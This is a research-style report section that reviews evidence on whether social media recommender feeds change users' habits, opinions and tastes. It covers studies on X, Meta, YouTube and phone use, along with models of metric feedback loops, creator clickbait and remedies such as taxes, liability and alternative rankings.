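One possible way to judge whether a change harms the users themselves is to ask them before they start using a feed which changes in themselves they would welcome, and later whether they are glad of the change. If they object both times, the change is a harm by their own standards. Many habits would probably fall into this group, since a person can feel a strong urge to use an app while wishing they used it less. If they approve both times, as the jazz student might, the change looks more like education.

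Cases are hard to judge when the two answers differ. Bob would object beforehand and approve afterwards whether the feed turned him into a conspiracy theorist or a lover of poetry. Telling those changes apart requires other evidence, such as whether the new belief is true, whether the person saw opposing arguments, and whether they could easily have stopped.

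## Detecting changed preferences in real users

Simulations can't show whether feeds change real people. Platforms have records of billions of real users. People who watched many outrage clips yesterday tend to watch many today, but yesterday's clips may have given them the taste, or they may have had it all along.

### Why viewing records are not enough

In one hypothetical population, tastes never change, and half the people watch outrage clips on 80% of days while the other half watch on 20%. In a second, everyone starts with the same tastes, but watching clips one day makes the chance of watching the next day 68%, and skipping makes it 32%. In both populations, 68% of the people who watched yesterday watch today, as do 32% of those who skipped.

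A third day of records would separate these two populations. Someone who watched on Monday and skipped Tuesday has a 50% chance of watching on Wednesday in the first population and a 32% chance in the second. Real people are harder to sort, because their interests also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the feed. A person who follows an election closely for a month will have a run of heavy viewing that looks just like a habit.

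People who watch a few highly partisan YouTube videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them later. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used their bots to check whether YouTube's recommender was responsible. After bursts of far-right videos, the bots that followed recommendations generally watched less partisan material than the person did, so the recommender probably did not cause the later viewing. The researchers conclude that a burst signals a change in the person's preferences. But bots cannot show what caused that change. The burst may have made the person want more of these videos, or a growing interest may have led to both the burst and the later viewing.

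Separating the two explanations requires something outside the person to determine how much they see. Random assignment does this, and so can an accident such as a regional outage, if it is unrelated to people's tastes.

In an experiment, researchers need to put both groups back on the same feed before comparing them, as in Google's study of ads blindness. Otherwise, one group will watch more clips just because its feed contains more of them.

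Changed preferences are hard to detect on a personalised feed because the recommendations depend on what each person has already watched. Hosseinmardi's team measured how long this effect lasts, using bots that watched 30 or 120 videos from the history of a heavy viewer of far-right content, then switched to the history of a moderate viewer. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, however long the earlier history. On the homepage, a few still appeared after 90, and they faded more slowly when the earlier history was longer. The bots packed months of viewing into two or three days, so the timing for real users may differ. Still, two groups of people could get different homepages for weeks after an experiment ended, so a researcher comparing their tastes would have to offer both groups the same videos.

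### Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed

The best evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X. In the summer of 2023, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could study both without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

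Of these, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed before the study and 1,206 the chronological one. The random assignment therefore created two experiments, turning the algorithm on for about half of the chronological users and off for about half of the algorithmic users. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For political opinions, positive numbers mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin view.

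| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (weak evidence) |
| Index of all opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | No clear change (+0.02) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No clear change |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No clear change |
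| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No clear change | No clear change |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. On individual questions, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

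Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Neither this gap nor party loyalty changed. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change.

The direction of the shift matches what the algorithm showed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, while the liberal share hardly differed. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one, and posts from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%. The change in opinions may have been a side effect of promoting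 engaging posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the algorithm was promoting whatever engaged people, which at that time happened to be conservative.

Participants in the study answered the final survey while still on their assigned feed, so the positive result doesn't show that their new opinions would have lasted after they left it. The evidence for persistence comes from the other experiment, in which people who stopped using the algorithm kept their opinions.

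### Why turning the algorithm off changed little

The estimate for turning the algorithm off is precise enough to rule out a decrease in conservatism as large as the increase from turning it on. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by looking at which accounts people followed.

They collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, and no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Those who switched away from it mostly kept the accounts they had. A chronological feed consists of posts from accounts the person follows, so new follows change that feed too. In the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, about 24% of posts came from conservative accounts, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched. There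 was no such gap before the experiment, though few participants supplied this data.

The algorithm shows people certain accounts, they follow some of them, and they keep getting those accounts' posts after the algorithmic feed is turned off. Longtime users of the algorithmic feed had presumably built up the lists of accounts they follow in the same way before the study began.

This explanation doesn't require any change in taste. Someone may always have enjoyed combative conservative commentary but not known where to find it. The algorithm then showed it to them, much as the Chinese short-video platform seems to have done with celebrity clips. What they see has changed, and their opinions may have changed with it, but they want the same kinds of posts as before.

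The difference could also come from the users themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences left the results much the same. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may differ in other ways, such as in their desire for control, and may react to it differently. The study also provides little evidence about people who are new to X.

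### A test of whether the person has changed

A follow-up experiment could separate a change in the person from a change in their surroundings. Researchers would recruit people who use the chronological feed and switch a random half of them to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Everyone would then use the chronological feed. For a random half of each group, a browser extension would hide posts from any account the person had started following during those seven weeks. Two months later, the researchers would survey everyone's opinions.

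| Explanation | Opinion gap with new accounts visible | Opinion gap with new accounts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The followed accounts sustain the new opinions | Remains | Fades |
| The person has changed in a lasting way | Remains | Remains |
| The effect depends on the algorithmic feed itself | Fades | Fades |

The study would need about four times as many chronological users as Gauthier and colleagues had if it is to test whether the gap depends on the new accounts as reliably as they measured the original effect. It needs twice as many groups, and each must be twice as large because the test compares two gaps. Hiding posts on a computer would also do little for someone who mainly uses X on a phone, so the extension would work better with the company's cooperation.

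Opinions are different from tastes, so the experiment needs a second part to measure tastes. The researchers could show both groups the same posts from unfamiliar accounts, with the names removed, and ask which they would like more of and which were worth their time. If the group exposed to the algorithm preferred outrage more than the control group did, their tastes had changed. The researchers could also show the control group the accounts that the exposed group had followed. If the control group followed them just as readily, the algorithm had probably only introduced people to accounts they would already have liked.

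### The null result at Facebook and Instagram

An earlier experiment tested only one of the X study's two changes, turning the algorithmic feed off. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election campaign. They randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users either to keep the algorithmic feed or to switch to a chronological one for three months.

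The change was large. People spent much less time on the two platforms, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that some of them moved to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and uncivil posts fell by almost half. But the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, news knowledge or turnout.

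Persistence could explain this result, although many people took it to mean that algorithms have little effect on politics. Suppose that years of algorithmic recommendations have led users to join groups that move their average score on some opinion from 50 to 53. An experiment then takes the algorithm away from half of them and leaves the groups in place. Both halves score 53, so the experiment finds no effect, even though the algorithm caused a shift of three points. Measuring that shift would require people who had never used the algorithm, and the Meta experiment had none. If Gauthier and colleagues had studied only the users who already had the algorithmic feed, they would have found no political effect either.

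Haugen made a similar objection when the results came out. She argued that thousands of users had joined very large groups before the experiment began, and that these groups would have filled even a chronological feed with problematic posts (Stars and Stripes, 2023). She also noted that Meta had already introduced some of its strongest election protections. These protections could have made the algorithmic feed milder than usual, leaving less of a difference to detect.

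The null result is equally compatible with Facebook's algorithm having shifted opinions earlier and with it never having shifted them. The chronological feed was also less uncivil but less trustworthy than the algorithmic one, and those differences could have pulled opinions in opposite directions. Iyer lists two further explanations from the researchers. Three months may have been too short, and people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an outsider, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

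Experiments that take people off a platform are a rough test of whether followed accounts sustain political effects, because they remove those accounts and groups along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced reported support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Both results fit the idea, but people who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends and gain free time, so the effects could have other causes.

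Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 participants, which changed how participants felt about the other party. The less targeted switch between feeds on X in 2023 may therefore have changed exposure to hostility too little to affect those feelings. The reranking experiment was too short to show whether the new feelings would have lasted.

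### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a quicker effect in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of these, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next one from four recommendations, for up to five videos. Half saw balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue. For the rest, three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. They surveyed everyone about a week beforehand and again immediately afterwards.

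The slanted lists changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos in conservatives' choices was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced lists, and the share in liberals' choices was 6 points higher. But people who picked at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted lists contained more videos from one side. The extra partisan viewing is therefore no evidence that people's tastes changed. To detect such a change, researchers need to test choices after exposure ends.

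Opinions barely moved. Liu and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1 and could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. All but two of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where slanted lists made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

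In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond to whether the series was liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect persuasion.

These results count against the idea that an evening on YouTube radicalises most viewers, at least on these two issues. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group. Unlike YouTube's recommendations, those in the study did not adapt to each viewer's history.

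Whether tiny effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. If each session shifted an opinion by 0.001 and nothing faded, 100 sessions would shift it by 0.1, which is a large change on this scale. If a tenth of the accumulated shift faded between sessions, the total would never exceed 0.01. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a survey taken right after one session.

X's larger effect after seven weeks could reflect slow accumulation. It could also have arisen because participants on X could follow new accounts, or because opinions about a current war or investigation are easier to change than opinions about gun control.

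### Habits that outlast a payment

Researchers have tested habits more directly than tastes or beliefs. For *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), 1,933 American adults installed an app that recorded their Android phone use in the spring and summer of 2020. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

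They wanted to separate habit formation from self-control problems, in which people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. Someone can have either without the other. One person may get into the habit of doing a daily crossword and be glad of it, while another gives in to a temptation every night without it growing stronger.

To test for habits, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus worth $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The app kept recording their use after the payments stopped.

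| Period | Bonus group's daily use compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the bonus began, after its announcement | −5 minutes (weak evidence) |
| Three weeks of payments | −56 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that | −12 minutes |

The last two rows are the evidence of habit formation. The bonus was randomly assigned, and by then nobody was being paid to stay off the apps, so earlier use must have affected later use in some way.

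To test for self-control problems, the researchers independently gave 60% of participants a feature that let them set daily time limits for their apps. Nobody paid them to use it, and changes took effect only the next day, so people had to decide in advance. The feature cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, and 78% of the group kept limits tight enough to constrain their use until the final weeks. People content with their use would have had little reason to restrict it.

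Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model. Each person has a stock of habit s, which changes with average daily use x from one three-week period to the next:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here ρ sets how much of the habit carries over, and each unit of s raises use by λ minutes. The decline from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12 gives ρ ≈ 0.30 and λ ≈ 1.15. Cutting use by one minute a day in one period therefore lowers use in the next by about a third of a minute a day (1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.34).

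Habits make self-control problems worse. A permanent cut of one minute a day eventually lowers the habit stock by ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.43, which removes another 0.49 minutes of use. That lowers the stock again, and the reductions add up to 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 2 minutes. The time limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. The model predicts that removing the self-control problem entirely would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, in the long run. A 2026 Brookings brief by the same team puts the share at about a third.

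That percentage is less certain than the raw results, because it depends on the model. If habits amplify the effect of time limits, the reduction should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded. The study also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and its volunteers were younger and more often female than American adults in general.

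The cause of the persistence is also uncertain. Allcott and colleagues say it could come from learning, or from friendships on the apps that weaken when people neglect them. A person whose friends have stopped messaging has less reason to open the app, even if their own urge to do so hasn't changed. As in the X experiment, it is therefore unclear whether people or their surroundings changed.

The experiment also changed how much people used the apps without changing the ranking. It shows that social media use is habit-forming, but not how much of the habit comes from the recommender. A platform could measure this by giving randomly chosen users a less gripping feed for some weeks, then returning them to the usual one and tracking how often they opened the app.

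### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for habits and weakest for tastes, which matter most to preference shaping.

| What might change | Strength of evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Habits | Strong for social media use, untested for ranking | Allcott and colleagues found lower use up to six weeks after payments ended |
| Followed accounts | Fairly strong on X | Gauthier and colleagues found a change after random assignment, but had account lists for only 556 of the chronological users |
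| Beliefs | Moderate | Opinions shifted on X, but the survey came before exposure ended, and Liu and colleagues found little change after one session |
| Tastes | Not yet shown | None of these experiments offered both groups the same unfamiliar items after exposure and asked what they valued |

The last row reflects a missing experiment more than a negative result. Platforms are well placed to run it, because many already keep holdout groups. They could show a holdout group and ordinary users the same hundred posts, in the same order, and ask which were worth their time. Different answers from the two groups would be much better evidence of changed tastes than differences in what they watch on their own feeds.

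## How advertising, short-term metrics and changing tastes reinforce one another

Advertising, short-term metrics and changing tastes can form a feedback loop, each strengthening the next. As the loop runs, some of the evidence about what started it disappears, so a test's result can depend on when the platform runs it.

### The loop, step by step

The loop begins with revenue, because a company is likely to keep the measures of its feed that track it. Luo and colleagues report that total engagement is the central business metric on the Chinese short-video platform that tried bedtime reminders. The company also sets the weights its ranking gives to viewing time, likes and shares according to its business goals.

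Engineers use minutes watched to judge new versions of the feed, often after a week or two. These tests favour content that holds attention now, so the winning version shows people more outrage clips. If repeated exposure gives people an appetite for the clips, they will watch more of them and rate them more highly. Minutes watched will then match their ratings, which makes the metric look accurate. The extra viewing also brings in more advertising revenue, so the company has two reasons to keep the metric.

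A smaller loop runs inside the recommender, and it doesn't require anyone's tastes to change. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how recommendations shape people's behaviour, which then becomes training data for later recommendations. Biases in the data therefore build up. For example, a recommender that rarely shows how-to videos collects little evidence about who would like them, so it keeps showing them rarely.

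Luo and colleagues measured this smaller loop. Their campaign altered at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user received in a day, yet total use of the app rose by 2.18% that week. The categories that gained most in people's feeds were those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos, so they think the recommender learned more about its users. The rise in the share of recommended videos that people played did not follow this pattern, though it probably would have if the campaign had given people a taste for celebrities. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranking does not control, didn't change.

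### The two videos, month by month

Suppose a platform ranks videos by minutes watched, so it shows everyone a nine-minute outrage clip instead of a five-minute how-to video. Users initially rate the video 4 and the clip 1. Each month of exposure adds 1 to the clip's rating and subtracts 0.25 from the video's, and the platform surveys its users at the end of each month.

| Time of survey | Video | Clip | What the survey suggests |
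|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 4 | 1 | Users prefer the video |
| Month 1 | 3.75 | 2 | Proxy error |
| Month 2 | 3.5 | 3 | A smaller proxy error |
| Month 3 | 3.25 | 4 | Nothing wrong |
| Month 4 | 3 | 5 | Nothing wrong |

In month one, the survey shows a proxy error, because the clip gets more minutes but users prefer the video by 1.75 points. From month three, users answer the same questions just as honestly, but the survey no longer shows a problem. Their tastes have shifted to match the metric, which is no better than before.

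Tracking how often people return, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, could reveal the problem in month one, but by month four users like the clip and may return more often because of it.

### Tests that expire

The survey could detect proxy error only for the first two months, and a test for interest conflict can also stop working over time. Suppose the platform shows the clip only because it earns more than the video, and advertisers then switch to a fixed monthly payment per user. If they switched in month one, the platform would change to the video, which users rate higher at that point, and this would reveal the conflict. If they switched in month four, the platform would keep the clip because users would by then prefer it, and an observer might wrongly conclude that revenue had never mattered.

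Comparing users with people who never saw the feed still works in month four, when the difference in tastes is largest, but only if the platform left some people out at random early on. If it sets up a holdout group in month four, the members will already rate the clip 5 and the video 3. Such a group could show whether the new taste fades, but not where it came from.

A platform could preserve these tests by asking new users to rate a fixed set of videos on the day they join, then asking about the same videos in the same words later. Tastes also change with age and fashion, so it would need a random comparison group of new users whose feed ignores watch time from the first day.

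Even a long-term holdout group could become contaminated. Luo and colleagues point out that recommenders learn from everyone's behaviour together, so the responses of treated users can change what the control group sees. This would make the estimates in their study too low. The holdout group would therefore need a recommender trained only on its own members' behaviour.

Dated company records remain useful as evidence even if users' preferences later change. If staff wrote a memo in month one saying that users preferred the video but the clip earned more, the memo would still show what the company knew then, whatever users say in month four.

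### When repairing one fault worsens another

Optimizing for long-term metrics can correct the errors of short-term ones, but it also rewards a system for changing its users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that platforms became interested in long-term metrics partly to reduce clickbait, and warns that the switch could allow slow manipulation that is harder to detect.

The two videos show how this could happen on a platform with no advertisers and a perfect measure of satisfaction. Suppose the platform tries to maximise the sum of users' end-of-month ratings for whatever it shows them. The video scores 4 every month. The clip scores 2, 3 and 4 in the first three months, then 5, the top of the scale, every month after that. After three months the video has a total of 12 and the clip 9. Both reach 24 after six months, and after a year the clip has 54 and the video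 48. A platform that plans a year ahead would therefore show the clip, accepting lower ratings at first to give users a taste that is easier to satisfy.

A better measure of value can also help a platform with a conflict of interest earn more at its users' expense. Suppose users stay as long as the average item is worth at least 2 to them, and their tastes don't change. A cautious platform that can't measure value might show equal numbers of videos and clips, which gives users an average of 2.5 and earns 2.8 cents per item. With an accurate measure, it would learn that it can show two clips for every video without losing users. They would then get an average of exactly 2, and the platform would earn about 3.1 cents per item. If the platform had been showing only clips, the measure would instead help users, because the platform would see that they were about to leave.

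*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) studies a related problem with products. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults are hidden at first. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and the user then discovers the fault at a rate γ. If the user keeps buying the product, discovering the fault takes 1/ρ + 1/γ on average, compared with 1/γ for a bad product without gloss. If discovery takes a week once the gloss is gone, a day of gloss extends the total from seven days to eight, and ten weeks of gloss extend it from one week to eleven.

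In the model, the platform learns from data about similar users which products are glossy, and users don't realise that it knows. When gloss is brief, this knowledge helps users because the platform steers them towards better products. When gloss lasts, the platform promotes glossy products, and its profits rise while users end up worse off than they would be without this knowledge. Having more products makes the harm worse, since the platform has more glossy ones to promote.

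The model involves prices and purchases, so it doesn't directly describe a free feed. But a platform that recorded how long people watched each clip and how much they later regretted it would also know which clips were glossy.

### What creators learn to make

Creators respond to the ranking too, which changes what the recommender has to choose from. After Facebook's 2018 overhaul of News Feed, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." Hagey and Horwitz report that his example was a list mocking white people, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal posts struggled. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, so it had its own reasons to complain. But Facebook's researchers heard much the same from political parties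 in Spain, which said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and "you use what works."

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this pressure. Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality and how much gaming to put into it. Gaming means tricks, such as clickbait, that raise engagement but make the post worse for the user. In their simplest example,

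engagement = quality + gaming

user's utility = baseline + quality − gaming/tolerance

creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming

The baseline is the value to the user of a post made without effort. γ is below 1, so gaming takes less effort than quality. A creator gains 1 if the platform shows their post. Users reject any post with negative utility, and the platform shows the most engaging of the rest.

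Suppose there are two creators, all users are alike, gaming is free, and the baseline and tolerance are both 1. Creators add as much gaming as users will accept and must improve the post to add more, so quality and gaming rise together. The table gives the average result for each ranking rule once neither creator can gain by changing strategy.

| The platform ranks by | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User's utility |
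|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking encourages better posts, but the higher quality lets creators add more gaming without losing users. Under random recommendations, creators put no effort into quality or gaming, and users are better off. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever users are alike and a post made without effort has some value to them. If it has none, users get zero value under both systems. When users differ in their tolerance for gaming, either system can be better for them. With many distinct kinds of user, engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking, because each creator aims at a small group and has little reason to invest.

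The model also predicts that people see higher-quality posts when gaming takes less effort. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking rules, as X has done, so creators spend less effort working out how to game them. But higher quality may not leave users better off. In the example, raising the effort gaming takes to half that of quality lowers the average quality of the posts people see from 0.67 to 0.14, yet raises users' utility from 0 to 0.08, because creators sometimes game less than users would accept.

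The real-world evidence is weaker. In data from the Twitter audit, Immorlica and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed) between how angry a tweet seemed and how many likes it got. They treat likes as a sign of quality, but likes also measure engagement, and people may like angry tweets.

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) gives better evidence that creators respond to engagement. In an experiment with 4.9 million users, Twitter showed some users' posts more prominently for two weeks. Each extra like, reply or share led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks, and the most responsive 1% to spend more than two extra minutes. People also posted more. The experiment didn't measure whether their posts became angrier or better, though in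 the toxicity experiment people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones.

*CHASE* (2026) simulates repeated adaptation to a ranking system. Over 20 rounds, one language model ranked documents and another rewrote them to rank higher. The features that the ranking rewarded became a worse guide to quality, as judged by a third model, though the pattern varied across the six subjects tested. The simulation concerns AI search, but creators who keep adapting to a feed's fixed metric could make that metric a worse guide to quality in the same way.

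Creators can also leave. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that rewards creators with exposure but lacks some of the information that creators and viewers have about themselves. In the model, the platform concentrates attention on fewer creators, and whole niche categories can disappear. If how-to creators quit before a platform corrects its metric, the new ranking will have fewer how-to videos to recommend.

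### Users who steer their own feeds

Users also adapt to the recommender. Someone may skip a song they enjoy because they don't want fifty more like it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested for this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, each of whom listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time.

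The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second group 6.4, although the songs came from the same pool. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end. On average, they gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest and spent less time on each song, presumably to teach the algorithm more quickly.

Participants told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, even though their instructions never mentioned likes. Some may still have been trying to please the researchers. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they steer their real feeds, for example by using private browsing or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

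Users' behaviour is harder to interpret when they use it to steer their feeds. If a platform announces that likes count for more, people may use the button more without enjoying anything more. A user who stops clicking on outrage clips may have lost interest, or may still be tempted but want to see fewer of them. A researcher looking for changed tastes would need to ask people about items when they know their answers will not affect their feed.

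Some people also try to steer other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users, and 32 said they had done so. Some campaigns, for example, ask people to engage with creators they think the algorithm suppresses. In the paper's model, a successful campaign improves recommendations for a neglected minority but also raises engagement, so a platform that profits from engagement gains from the campaign.

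### Which links researchers have measured

No study has followed the whole loop on one platform. The evidence for its separate links varies a great deal.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Revenue affects which metrics and changes a company keeps | Company records show some such decisions, but not how typical they are |
| Short tests favour content that holds attention now | Measured in several long experiments, though full reversals may be rare |
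| The recommender learns from responses to what it showed | Measured in a field experiment by Luo and colleagues |
| Exposure raises appetite | Measured for the habit of using social media, only modelled for tastes in content |
| Changed tastes make the metric look accurate | Only modelled |
| Creators adapt to the ranking | Measured for how much they post; testimony and models for gaming |
| Users steer their feeds | Measured in a laboratory, self-reported on real platforms |

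A loop can also keep content in a feed without changing anyone's tastes, as the accounts that people newly followed on X did.

The loop's effect depends on its strength. Suppose showing someone ten extra clips a week leads the recommender to add five more, which leads it to add two or three more, and so on. The total approaches 20 extra clips a week, double the original increase. If ten extra clips led to ten or more further clips, the feed would keep shifting until something else, such as boredom, stopped it.

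The bedtime campaign changed total use by about 2% in the first week and about 1% for the next six weeks, after which the effect was too small to detect. But the campaign was a very small push. Months of outrage clips might have a more lasting effect, and measuring it would require following new users from the day they joined.

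## Choosing remedies when the cause is uncertain

Legislatures, courts and platforms usually have to choose a remedy before anyone has run the experiments that would identify the cause. Most remedies act on one cause, so a remedy aimed at the wrong one can waste effort or do new harm.

### Matching remedies to diagnoses

| Remedy | Diagnosis it suits | Likely result if that diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
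| Ranking by surveys or other better measures | Proxy error | A profit-seeking platform ignores the measure, or uses it to learn how much users will put up with. If tastes have changed, the surveys endorse the new ones |
| Liability for harm | Interest conflict | A platform that can't tell which items do harm removes anything that looks risky |
| Taxes on advertising, or a different source of revenue | Interest conflict | The platform goes on misreading its users, with less money to find out what they want |
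| Outside control of the ranking | Interest conflict | The new ranker repeats the old mistakes if it relies on the same clicks |
| Limits on repeated exposure | Preference shaping | People see less of something they have always valued |
| Resets of learned profiles and followed accounts | Preference shaping | The recommender loses accurate information, then relearns it from the same behaviour |
| Monitoring of shifts in taste | Preference shaping | The platform spends money and finds little |
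| Long-run holdouts | Myopia | The company confirms that the harmful version pays, and keeps it |

A flat tax on advertising revenue would not change which item a platform prefers. The nine-minute outrage clip earns 3.6 cents and the five-minute how-to video earns 2.0, so a 50% tax would leave 1.8 and 1.0, and the clip would still earn more. To change the ranking, the tax rate has to be higher on revenue from the extra minutes. A tax that took all revenue after an item's first five minutes would leave the platform 2.0 cents from either one. Taxing single items would be impractical, but a legislature could tax revenue from a user's third hour of the day more heavily than revenue from the first.

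Liability depends on harm rather than revenue. If damages for the clip averaged more than 1.6 cents per viewing, the platform would do better to recommend the how-to video. But courts would have to trace harm to particular ranking decisions. A platform that can't tell harmful items from helpful ones may also respond by removing a whole subject, so a teenager looking for videos about recovering from depression could lose them along with the videos that make depression worse.

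A reset has to include the accounts people follow, because those accounts kept supplying similar posts to people who stopped using X's algorithmic feed. The effect of a reset may also wear off quickly. In tests with YouTube bots, the sidebar adapted to a new viewing pattern within 30 to 40 videos, so someone who still clicks on outrage after a reset could soon get the old feed back.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

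*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of outside control on a large scale, using a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The extension intercepted the 30 to 50 items each platform was about to show and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, delete or add posts. Each participant received either the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives, the same one on all three platforms.

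The table gives each ranking's effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations. The polarisation index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from the other party.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear change |
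| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No clear change |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | No clear change |
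| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and ideologically varied outlets, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person in the middle of the population by about one percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the drop equals roughly two and a half years of growth.

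The team preregistered ten main outcomes, and passing the usual 5% threshold is weaker evidence when there are ten chances to do so. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar fall of 2.1 points when they demoted hostile posts on X. The effect is probably real, though small.

The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly those who received Add News or Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these two rankings may have pushed out posts people valued, since they added material from accounts the user didn't follow.

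People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The Facebook result fits interest conflict, because people spent less time on a feed that was better for society. But the loss was small enough that a company that gave much weight to polarisation could have accepted it.

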